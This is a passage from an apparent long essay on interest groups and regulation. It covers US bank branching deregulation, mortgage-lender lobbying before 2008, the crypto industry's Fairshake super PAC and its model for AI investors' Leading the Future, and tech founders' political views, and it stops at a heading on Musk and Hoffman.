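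The barriers to banking across state lines fell too. Maine passed a law in 1975 that let out-of-state companies buy its banks, and 38 states joined regional or national agreements that allowed such purchases between 1984 and 1988. In 1994 Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act, which ended nearly all the remaining limits on interstate banking.

Kroszner and Strahan wanted to know why some states moved so much earlier than others. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state reforms in a given year if it has not done so already. In 1979 Ohio was the only one of 34 remaining states to reform, a rate of about 3 percent. In 1988 six of the remaining 16 did, a rate of 38 percent. The model has the form

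hazard = p·t^(p−1) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where t is the number of years since 1970. The first part lets the chance of reform rise over time in every state alike, which happens when p is greater than 1. The second part raises or lowers it according to each state's characteristics x in that year. The same equation, rearranged, gives the number of years a state should expect to wait. The average wait was 15.8 years.

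Kroszner and Strahan measured small banks' strength partly by the share of a state's banking assets held by banks below the state's median size, which averaged 11 percent. They also compared small banks' capital (a bank's own money, which absorbs losses) with that of large banks. They measured the strength of small firms, which rely on banks for credit, by the share of business establishments with fewer than twenty employees. They included insurance companies because some states let banks sell insurance, and a bank with many branches would be a tougher competitor in those states.

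They compared two theories. If interest groups decide, reform should come later where the groups that gain from the limits are strong. If legislators serve the public, reform should come earlier where the limits do the most harm. The table shows how the wait for reform changes when each measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

| Measure | Estimated change in the wait | If interest groups decide | If the public interest decides |
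|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of assets | 4.7 years longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Small banks' relative capital | 2.4 years longer | Longer | Longer |
| Insurers' relative size, where banks may sell insurance | 3.5 years longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Small firms' share of establishments | About 3 years shorter | Shorter | Shorter |

States where inefficient small banks held the largest share of assets waited longest to reform. This is the most informative result, because legislatures that cared only about the public would have acted first in those states. A one-standard-deviation increase in Democratic control of a state's government also delayed reform by about two years.

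The insurance result is less reliable because it loses statistical significance once the model controls for regional differences. The small-bank result comes mostly from lasting differences between states, and hardly at all from changes within a state over time. A state with a long-standing suspicion of big-city finance might therefore have kept both its small banks and its branching limits, even if the banks had no influence. Strict limits also keep banks small, so the limits could explain the small banks rather than the reverse. Kroszner and Strahan partly address this by controlling for unit banking laws, which barely changes the estimates. The result for small banks' capital is more reliable because it appears both between states and within states over time.

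Events after reform support their guesses about what each group wanted. Small banks lost market share, and borrowers paid lower interest rates. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, an article on the same reforms, found that banks' loan losses and operating costs fell sharply, largely because well-run banks took business from poorly run ones.

Kroszner and Strahan measured what each group had at stake and how long the rule survived in 39 places that decided separately. They did not use donation records, which can show that small banks paid legislators but not whether the rule would have lasted as long without the payments. A national campaign, like the one the cryptocurrency industry later funded, produces many donation records but involves only one Congress, so researchers can't compare decisions across legislatures.

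One vote in Congress on interstate branching was close enough to analyse. On 14 November 1991 the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 to add interstate branching to a larger banking bill, which later failed. Representatives were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote yes if small banks' share of bank assets in their state was one standard deviation higher. Where banks could sell insurance, a larger insurance industry lowered the chance of a yes vote by about 13 points. Small banks' capital and the share of small firms had no significant effect. Party mattered more than any of the interest groups, with Democrats 35 points less likely to vote yes. The amendment also limited some of national banks' insurance and real estate powers, so the vote didn't measure opinion on branching alone. The important votes on the 1994 law were too lopsided to analyse.

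### Cash machines and credit scores

None of this explains why laws that had hardly changed since the Great Depression began to change in the 1970s. Kroszner and Strahan think technology had made the protection less valuable. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from 9,750 in 1978 to 61,117 in 1985, so customers depended less on a bank in their own town. Money market funds, which let savers keep money with a distant investment company and write cheques on it, grew from $4 billion in 1975 to $242 billion in 1985. Cheaper travel and telephone calls also made distant banks easier to use.

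Lending changed more slowly. Unlike a newcomer, a small-town banker knew which shopkeepers paid their debts. Credit scoring, which uses standardized data to predict whether a borrower will repay, let a large bank lend without knowing anybody in town.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's only bank earns an extra $1 million a year because the law keeps out a city bank. The city bank could earn $600,000 a year there, so the local bank has more to spend on persuading legislators. Then cash machines and money market funds cut the value of the local bank's protection to $500,000, and credit scoring raises what the city bank could earn to $800,000. The city bank can now outspend the local bank, although nobody has changed their opinion about banking. Small businesses may also switch sides, because they no longer need a lender who knows them personally.

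In this account, technology changed the winning coalition by changing what each member stood to gain. This is plausible, but Kroszner and Strahan tested it less directly than the rest of their argument, because their model compares states and cash machines spread across the whole country. They accept that a general turn against regulation could also explain why reform sped up. The country deregulated airlines and trucking at around the same time, for reasons unrelated to cash machines. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, which ended in a taxpayer bailout, may also have shown voters the cost of lenders tied to one place, although a state's own bank failures did not affect when it reformed.

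The small banks protected their position as incumbents by defending rules that kept out particular competitors. As technology undermined the banks, their defence gave way, and it gave way sooner where they were financially weak. Fear of displacement would suggest that they should have fought hardest at that point. The result fits Acemoglu and Robinson's point that elites block change when they have a position worth defending.

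### What openness does to resistance

Rajan and Zingales (2003), in *The Great Reversals*, made a similar argument about whole countries. They asked why established firms so often oppose financial development, or changes that make it easier for people with good projects to raise money from strangers. A large manufacturer can invest its own profits or borrow on its reputation, so better financial markets mainly help its future competitors. Established banks also have a reason to object, because public information about borrowers makes their private relationships less valuable.

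By most measures, countries were more financially developed in 1913 than in 1980. The French stock market, for example, was worth 78 percent of national output in 1913 and 9 percent in 1980. This decline is easier to explain if politics can set finance back than if finance simply grows as countries get richer.

Their theory predicts that opposition weakens when a country opens to both foreign trade and foreign capital. Trade cuts established firms' profits and forces them to invest, so they need outside money. If only trade is open, they can ask the government for cheap loans reserved for them. Free movement of capital makes such favours harder to arrange, and it lets the largest firms borrow abroad. Money market funds probably had a similar effect on small-town banks by letting local savings leave. The international evidence is weaker than the state evidence, though, because countries choose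 how open to be, and the same interest groups may influence that choice.

### Lobbying and mortgages before 2008

Small banks had defended an old rule against their competitors, whereas mortgage lenders in the years before the 2008 financial crisis lobbied on proposed rules that would have restricted their own business. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compares what lenders lobbied about with the loans they made. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that two large lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent $20.5 million and $8.7 million respectively on political donations and lobbying from 2002 through 2006, trying to defeat laws against predatory lending.

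Lobbying reports do not divide spending by topic, so Igan and colleagues read the lists of bills in them and picked out those on mortgage lending and related securities. They split each firm's total spending evenly among the issues it had listed, then counted a share of the money for the relevant issues based on how many of the bills were ones they had picked out. For example, a firm that spent $300 on banking, housing and trade would be assigned $100 for each. If it named two bills in total under banking and housing, and one was about mortgages, half of the $200 for those two issues would count as spending on mortgage rules. This method is crude, but another way of dividing the money gave the same results.

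The researchers matched about 250 of these firms to lenders in the records that mortgage companies must file under federal law. Those records cover around 90 percent of the market. The combined data included almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas, so the researchers could compare lenders that lobbied with those that did not. Nobody could do the same for AI developers today, because there is no comparable public record of how much risk each one takes.

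Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and these lenders' ratios were 0.15 higher, or an extra $9,000 of debt for a household earning $60,000. Lenders that lobbied only on unrelated financial issues, such as money laundering, did not make larger loans relative to income, so a general tendency to lobby does not explain the difference. When states passed laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied most cut their loan-to-income ratios more than others did, which suggests that the laws restricted them more.

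An increase of one standard deviation in lobbying spending was also associated with an 11 percent rise in the share of loans a lender securitized (sold on to investors) and with lending growth that was 3 percentage points higher. By 2008, delinquency rates were higher in areas where the lobbying lenders had expanded fastest. An increase of one standard deviation in that expansion was associated with a delinquency rate almost 1.5 percentage points higher, and the relationship held when Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where the housing bust was worst, were excluded.

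The lobbying lenders' shares fell an extra 37 percent around the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers and gained an extra 27 percent when the government announced its bailout. Lenders that had lobbied on these issues received almost 60 percent of the bailout money.

Igan and colleagues do not claim that lobbying caused the risky loans. Lenders inclined to take risks may have had more reason to lobby. At the conference where they presented the work, Frederic Mishkin raised the possibility that large firms both lobby more and make more risky loans, according to a summary titled *Discussion* (2011). The estimates control for size, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Igan and colleagues also note that 93 percent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but this is weaker evidence because most bills in Congress fail.

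The lenders' motives are even harder to establish. Some may have taken more risk because they expected the government to rescue them or regulators to treat them leniently. Large lenders lobbied more and were more likely to get bailout money, which fits this explanation. But lobbying on any financial subject should have won lenders useful allies, and only lobbying on mortgage rules was associated with riskier loans.

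Other executives may have sincerely believed that house prices would hold up and that new rules would block good loans. Two findings count against this. The gap in loan-to-income ratios widened in 2005–07, when housing already showed signs of trouble, and the lenders that lobbied sold a growing share of their loans, which confident lenders should have wanted to keep. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because an optimist short of cash might sell loans to make more of them. Executives might also have cared more about immediate profits than about losses several years away.

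Igan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of lax rules from that of special treatment. Among lenders that were already risky in 1999, those that lobbied later had loan-to-income ratios 0.14 higher than those that did not. Both groups faced the same rules, so the researchers attribute the difference to favours that the lobbying lenders received or expected. Among lenders that did not lobby, the risky ones had ratios 0.16 higher than the rest, which the researchers attribute to lax rules. They conclude that the two effects were about equal. But the 0.14 could also reflect greater optimism among the lenders that lobbied, so it doesn't show what those executives believed. In *Bank Lobbying* (2019), a later survey of the research, Igan and Lambert find the evidence as a whole consistent with regulatory capture. That seems a fair reading of what the lobbying achieved, though some of the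 lobbyists may have believed everything they told Congress.

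## Cryptocurrency: the campaign fund that AI investors copied

The small banks and mortgage lenders lobbied to keep businesses they already had. Cryptocurrency companies were newcomers to finance, and they went into politics because they thought a regulator could use old rules to shut them down. AI investors later copied the campaign fund that these companies built for the 2024 elections.

### What the industry feared

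A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can trade without a bank because a network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns what. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities, such as stocks and bonds. Gary Gensler, who chaired it from 2021 to January 2025, argued that most tokens were securities too. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1946, a security exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Buying a new token because its developers promise great things seems to fit that description fairly well.

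If Gensler was right, much of the industry was breaking the law. Issuers would have to register their tokens and publish financial statements, and trading platforms would have to register as exchanges. The SEC sued the payments company Ripple Labs in December 2020 and Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023. The companies replied that Congress had written the rules for company shares, and that a token often has no company behind it to register it. The consumer group Public Citizen found in 2024 that four of the eight corporations giving to crypto super PACs had settled SEC charges or were still facing them. Ripple reportedly faced nearly $2 billion in penalties, but a judge later set them at $125 million.

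According to Fortune (2024), Democrats and Republicans were working together on several crypto bills until the exchange FTX collapsed just before the 2022 elections. Many Democrats then began to worry about consumers, while Republicans grew angry at Gensler and at Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom they suspected of directing him.

Banks, stockbrokers and stock exchanges already held the kinds of licence that Gensler wanted crypto companies to get. Strict enforcement put no new burden on them and held back a competitor, much as truck weight limits had helped the railways in Stigler's study. The crypto companies, like the truckers, were resisting rules that burdened them. Incumbents do this too, but the crypto companies had little established position in finance to protect, and they feared a government agency. Fear of backlash comes closest to explaining their position, though the backlash had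 already begun by 2023. Coinbase is a partial exception, because it was already dominant among American crypto exchanges, and a licensing law that it could easily afford might have protected it from smaller rivals.

### Where the money came from

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, registered with the FEC on 23 March 2023, a day after Coinbase disclosed that the SEC was preparing to sue it. The organizers must have started work earlier, so the timing is probably a coincidence. The large donations began that autumn, after the SEC had sued Coinbase.

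Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a page from a tracker run by the software engineer and writer Molly White, lists the fund's donors up to the autumn of 2024. Coinbase and its staff had given $46.5 million, Ripple $45 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $44 million. These three sources supplied more than four fifths of the donations on the list. Jump Crypto, a trading firm, gave $15 million, and the Winklevoss twins, who founded the exchange Gemini, gave $5 million between them. Andreessen Horowitz had a direct interest in the result, since its $7.6 billion crypto arm had invested in Coinbase, according to Fortune (2024).

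Public Citizen calculated in *Big Crypto, Big Spending* that 53 percent of Fairshake's money had come directly from corporations by August 2024. It also argued that some of Coinbase's gifts might be illegal because the company was a federal contractor, which Coinbase denied.

Fairshake spent on candidates from both parties and passed money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) shows that in 2023 and 2024 Fairshake took in $260.1 million and spent $40.7 million on elections in its own name. Defend American Jobs spent $57.8 million and Protect Progress $34.5 million, bringing the network's election spending to $133 million. Adding up the three committees' receipts would count some money twice, because Defend American Jobs got at least $54.6 million from Fairshake, according to Follow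 the Crypto's *Defend American Jobs*. Fairshake still had $64.2 million at the end of 2024.

### Rewards and punishments

The network judged candidates on a single issue. It bought advertising for friendly legislators, often in modest amounts and in seats they were going to win anyway. On 1 October 2024, for example, Defend American Jobs reported buying $100,000 of advertising for each of three Republicans on the House committee that handles financial regulation. But the network spent more than half of the $133 million on four Senate races, which Follow the Crypto ranks as its largest.

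| Candidate | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno, Republican, Ohio | $40.1 million in support | Beat Sherrod Brown by 206,434 votes |
| Elissa Slotkin, Democrat, Michigan | $10.0 million in support | Won by 19,006 votes |
| Katie Porter, Democrat, California primary | $10.0 million against | Finished third and went no further |
| Ruben Gallego, Democrat, Arizona | $10.0 million in support | Won by 80,574 votes |

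Very few of the advertisements were about crypto. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) describes one that praised Slotkin on border security and others about Gallego's military service. Another credited a North Carolina Democrat with bringing rural internet to his district. The commercials for Moreno mentioned neither crypto nor Brown, according to The Washington Times (2024), and one promoted Moreno's support for Donald Trump's economic plans. Leaving crypto out makes sense as campaigning, because few people choose a senator based on crypto regulation. Dennis Kelleher, who runs the financial reform group Better Markets, objected that the industry could claim a public mandate for crypto that voters had never given it. Common Dreams (2024) quotes him comparing the ads to a Ford campaign that never mentions cars.

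Porter, a House member, was running for an open Senate seat. Fairshake reportedly saw her as a future ally of Warren, according to *Fairshake*, a profile by the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project. Fairshake spent a quarter of its own election budget opposing her and nothing supporting her opponents. One advertisement said she had taken money from pharmaceutical, oil and bank executives, a claim the Sacramento Bee rated mostly false. Google took down another for breaking its advertising rules, according to Follow the Crypto's *California Senate election*. After Porter lost, Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress", The Columbian reported.

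The boast was useful to the industry because other politicians could hear it. Suppose a senator thinks voting against a crypto bill carries a one in twenty chance of drawing $10 million of attack ads. Hardly any of her voters care about the bill, so she gains little by opposing it, and even a small risk may change her vote. A fund with $40 million to spend can pay for only four such attacks, but dozens of senators may worry about being targeted.

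Fairshake's effort to punish Brown was harder to reconcile with its support for both parties. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the crypto industry's main critics, but his seat could also help decide which party controlled the Senate. Ron Conway, a prominent Democratic donor, broke with Fairshake over its support for Brown's opponent, Moreno, according to The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics*.

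### Would the targets have lost anyway?

Porter very probably would have lost anyway. California sends the top two finishers in its primary to the general election, whatever their party, and she came a distant third. The political scientists consulted for *Fact-checking Rep. Katie Porter’s claims that billionaires ‘rigged’ California’s Senate primary* (Czopek and Jacobson, 2024) gave more weight to her own weaknesses and to the years that the winner, Adam Schiff, had spent cultivating California voters. Schiff also ran ads that drew Republicans' attention to Steve Garvey, a former baseball player, who took second place.

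Brown's case is closer. After the election, Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. *President-elect Trump's short coattails* (Winograd and Hais, 2025) found that Brown got 108,669 more votes than Kamala Harris, while Moreno ran 322,733 behind Trump, and concluded that Republican strength in Ohio was too much for Brown. To have decided the race, the crypto money would have had to move more than 103,000 people from Brown to Moreno, at about $390 each. That isn't impossible, but this was the most expensive Senate race in Ohio's history, and voters had already seen many advertisements.

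Michigan's Senate seat is the one that crypto money is most likely to have decided in 2024. The network spent about $10 million to help Slotkin, a Democrat, and a switch of fewer than 10,000 votes would have defeated her. The industry got much less attention for this race than for Ohio.

Brown ran again in 2026, for the seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. The industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than one and a half times what it spent in 2024, but he won. He led the Republican Jon Husted by 1.9 points with 88 percent of the vote counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026). Stevenson quotes David Niven, an Ohio political scientist, who said before the vote that the biggest factor was Trump's collapsing popularity. Brown lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans, and won in 2026, a bad one, which suggests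 that the national mood mattered more than the spending. The comparison is limited, because he faced different opponents and the money may have narrowed his lead in 2026.

The win rates Fairshake claimed, 91 percent in 2024 and about 92 percent in 2026, exaggerate its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the 2026 races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing causes. The method used against Porter failed in Illinois, where crypto PACs spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary. One of their ads linked her to a convicted former state politician and did not mention crypto, according to Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads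 in Illinois* (2026). She won the primary and then the seat.

### What Congress did

The industry got much of what it wanted in 2025. The SEC dropped its suit against Coinbase in February, a month after Gensler left. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. It requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for every dollar of tokens. Banks had worried that savers would move their deposits into stablecoins, and the law forbids issuers to pay interest.

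Fairshake had little to do with the change at the SEC. It and its affiliates stayed out of the presidential race, and Trump, who had promised to make the United States the world's crypto capital, would have replaced Gensler regardless of who held Ohio's Senate seat.

Brown's defeat also made less difference to the stablecoin law than the industry's supporters suggest. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as head of the Banking Committee, said the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. But Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 election. If Brown had won, they would still have had 52, enough to control the committee and take the chair from him. The Senate passed the law 68 to 30, so Moreno's vote did not decide it either.

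Fear is a more plausible route. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so this one needed Democrats, and 18 of them voted for it. Some had supported crypto legislation before Fairshake existed, and Slotkin and Gallego had benefited from its money. Others may have believed that crypto money had beaten Brown, which would have given them a reason to vote yes even if the belief was wrong. No filing can show how many reasoned this way. Stablecoin reserves are also a narrow, technical subject, like the telephone line prices on which de Figueiredo and Edwards found signs of influence.

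The industry's larger aim was the Clarity Act, which would settle which tokens the SEC regulates and which fall to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency that crypto companies preferred. The House passed it in July 2025. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the Senate blocked it in September 2026. An election was two months away, and the industry had one of the largest campaign funds in the country, which suggests that senators feared Fairshake less than its donors had hoped.

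### The people who took the method to AI

Andreessen and Horowitz are the clearest link between the crypto and AI campaign funds. They were among Fairshake's largest donors from October 2023 onwards, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) lists them and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman among the technology leaders who put $50 million into the AI super PAC network Leading the Future.

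Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, spoke for Fairshake throughout the 2024 campaign. He told reporters in advance which Senate races it planned to enter, and claimed credit afterwards. He was one of Leading the Future's two leaders from the start.

Chris Lehane, a political strategist who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, advised the crypto industry and joined Coinbase's board in July 2024. That October, Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker that Lehane had helped design Fairshake's strategy. By then Lehane also led global affairs at OpenAI.

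The AI investors' network closely resembles the crypto one. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, points out that Leading the Future also has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big, and that its advertisements are mostly about subjects other than AI. But crypto donors could spend heavily on an issue that hardly anyone else cared about, while many voters care about AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. A candidate attacked by AI investors can tell voters who is paying for the ads and expect many of them to care.

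## Technology donors from 2017 to 2024: how far they moved, and why

In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president, and Elon Musk did so the same week. At the time, Andreessen and Horowitz were also paying for a crypto fund that backed candidates of both parties. A 2017 survey gives a fairly good picture of what technology founders believed earlier, which helps in judging whether people like these three changed their minds.

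### What founders wanted in 2017

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed technology founders and chief executives in the last week of February 2017 for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They took names from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and contacted 4,245 people, of whom 691 replied. Most were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion from investors. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 donors to the two parties and 1,636 members of the public that week.

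Three quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 percent Trump. This 66-point gap was wider than Clinton's margin among voters in the two counties at the heart of Silicon Valley, according to Good Authority's *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017).

On most issues the founders agreed with Democrats, and sometimes went further. About 83 percent supported higher taxes on people making more than $1 million a year, and 82 percent wanted universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Eighty-seven percent supported free trade agreements, and 96 percent supported same-sex marriage. More than half wanted more immigration, a share 15 points higher than among ordinary Democrats.

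Regulation was the exception. About 82 percent of founders thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70 percent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. Three quarters wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors. The researchers averaged the answers on each subject into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most liberal. On regulation, founders scored 0.15 lower than ordinary Republicans and 0.05 lower than Republican donors.

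The researchers also asked people to choose between four combinations of policies.

| Should the government tightly regulate business, and should it tax the wealthy to fund social programmes? | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
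| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Only 24 percent of founders said they would like a government that provided nothing but defence and police, compared with 44 percent of ordinary Democrats, although people often call the founders' outlook libertarian.

The survey is a better guide to founders in general than to the largest donors of 2024. The typical respondent ran a company with about 100 employees, and very few people in any such sample are as rich as Musk or Andreessen.

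### Values or self-interest

To find out how much of founders' opposition to regulation came from values rather than from protecting their companies, Broockman and colleagues asked about businesses in which founders had no stake. They asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent thought it fair for Uber and 96 percent for florists. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought it unfair for florists. Founders who only wanted to defend their own industry should have cared less about the florists.

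In a second experiment, people rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed with the standard statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. For some, "the technology industry" replaced "business", and others saw the financial or pharmaceutical industry instead. Naming technology raised founders' agreement by 0.28 points, and naming finance lowered it by 0.50. Among Democratic donors, naming technology raised agreement by 0.46, and naming finance lowered it by 0.32. The gap between technology and finance was therefore 0.78 in both groups, which suggests that founders weren't making an exception for their own industry.

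This experiment is less convincing than the one about florists. The gap was only 0.39 among ordinary Democrats, so founders favoured technology over finance more strongly than ordinary Democrats did. Founders averaged 2.61 on the original question, almost the same as ordinary Democrats at 2.58. They differed from ordinary Democrats much more on specific questions, such as those about unions and firing workers.

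The researchers then compared views on regulating three technology products (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) with views on regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders were more opposed to regulation than Democrats by 0.095 points for the technology products and 0.083 points for the other industries. The difference is not statistically significant.

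In March 2018 the researchers put the same questions to Stanford undergraduates. Some 57 percent of computer science majors chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 percent of biology majors. The computer scientists agreed with founders about Uber and the florists, but their views on unions were similar to those of other Democrats. They had no companies to protect yet, although some surely expected to start one. Founders probably brought some of their views into the industry and picked up others, such as their dislike of unions, by running a business.

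Many founders would oppose a new rule even if it cost them nothing, so a founder's lobbying against an AI law is weak evidence that the founder is protecting a market.

### Who had moved by 2024

Billionaires moved furthest. According to The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025), those who made their fortunes in technology or finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, and about $509 million more to Republicans than to Democrats in 2024. The Post does not separate the two industries, so financiers may account for much of the change. The $509 million may also include the $294 million that Musk spent on federal and state races. If it does, the others still gave $215 million more to Republicans, a swing of about $400 million since 2020.

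Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, moved less than the headlines implied. The technology news site Pirate Wires (2024) added up the donations of the most influential ones for 2024 up to June and found $11.9 million for Democrats and $2.8 million for Republicans. That count excludes any donations made after the July endorsements. But McLymore (2024) reported in *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris* that more than 100 venture capitalists signed a letter supporting Harris in August.

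Partners at some firms disagreed about whom to support. John O'Farrell, one of Andreessen and Horowitz's partners, backed Harris. Doug Leone, the former head of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, endorsed Trump, while his longtime partner Michael Moritz wrote that technology leaders who backed Trump were "making a big mistake", according to Fortune (2024).

Executives as a group moved left between 2001 and 2022, mainly because new people replaced those who left. Reilly Steel, a law professor at Columbia University, used political donations to estimate the ideology of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies in all industries. About half were conservative in 2001. By 2022 only 35 percent were conservative, and 45 percent were liberal. Leaders in technology moved considerably to the left. Some people had taken Andreessen's turn as a sign that the trend was reversing, so Steel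 extended the data through 2024. The movement to the left had levelled off but had not reversed.

Steel's main measure assumes that a person's ideology never changes, so it is poor at detecting converts, but a version that lets each person's score vary over time gave much the same result. *The Partisan Realignment of American Business* (Hersh and Shah, 2025) found something similar by asking business leaders, many of whom thought companies were increasingly aligned with Democrats.

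Although corporate leaders are moving left, Steel found that the average dollar they give still leans right, and more so since about 2012 than at the start of the century. Both findings can be true because a donor who gives $100 million counts only once when people are counted but outweighs thousands of colleagues when dollars are counted.

Employees favored the Democratic candidate almost as heavily in 2024 as in 2020. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley reportedly pouring money into Biden coffer* reports Wired's figures for the 2020 race. Staff at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had given about $4.6 million to Joe Biden and $190,000 to Trump, so 96 percent went to Biden. McLymore's figures for the same five companies in September 2024 add up to about $6 million for Harris and $330,000 for Trump, or 95 percent for Harris.

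The Democratic share is lower in counts that go beyond the presidential race. In 2020 it was 88 percent among Google's employees and 77 percent among Amazon's, according to The Markup's *Big Tech’s Year of Big Political Spending* (2020). For the 2024 cycle, Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the share was about 80 percent across the communications and electronics sector, and similar at Google and Microsoft. If the two counts are comparable, the Democratic share at Google may have fallen slightly.

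Even Musk's staff did not follow him politically. Workers at Tesla, SpaceX and X gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in the 2024 cycle, according to *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024).

David Sacks, an investor who held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, argued that many people in Silicon Valley were hiding their real preferences. Trump supporters who feared their colleagues' reaction would not show up in donation records, which are public, but they could still vote for him in secret. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68 to 28 percent for Harris. The county swung 8 points toward Trump, the same as California as a whole. If large numbers of technology workers had quietly changed sides, the county would probably have swung further than the state.

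Open switching was rare too. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024) reports that about 3 percent of the area's donors who gave to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the next cycle. But a few rich converts can matter more than thousands of loyal employees. Sacks's fundraiser had about 80 guests and raised $12 million, according to one of Trump's representatives. That is nearly twice what employees of all five large companies had given to both nominees by September.

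### Andreessen and Horowitz

Andreessen supported Clinton in 2016. On 5 July 2024, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they named "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the established Big Tech companies. They wrote that their firm's political work was "entirely focused" on defending these start-ups. Eleven days later, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates' technology policies and said they supported Trump.

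Andreessen and Horowitz gave three main reasons for endorsing Trump: taxes, AI and crypto. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) quotes Andreessen calling the Biden administration's proposal to tax unrealized capital gains "the final straw". The proposal was a 25 percent annual tax on the rise in value of things a person still owns. If an investor's shares in private companies rose from $200 million to $300 million on paper, she would owe $25 million, although she had sold nothing and might not be able to find a buyer. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) argues that the two men worried less about their own tax bills than about the venture capital business, which could hardly operate under such a tax. It adds that this probably made the tax unlikely to happen.

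The Little Tech argument has some merit, because a fixed cost that Google would barely notice can close a start-up. But anyone who mainly wanted to protect small companies from large ones should have welcomed the Biden administration's antitrust cases against Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, an essay in an economics newsletter, explains that venture investors often didn't because they make much of their money by selling start-ups to those same companies, and strict merger control makes such sales harder. A critic in Tech Policy Press mocked the idea that a start-up benefits when Facebook or Google buys it. The agenda is best understood as a defence of start-up investors, whose interests overlap with those of start-ups but who also profit when Big Tech grows by buying them.

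Their donations suggest that crypto mattered more to them than the Republican Party did. Fortune (2024) reported that by July 2024 Fairshake had received more of their money than any other recipient. Andreessen's half of the $44 million would be $22 million, compared with the $3 million that, according to Jones, he gave to Republican candidates and committees between the start of 2023 and late October 2024. He and Horowitz later gave $12.5 million each to Leading the Future, which also backs candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

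### Musk and Hoffman

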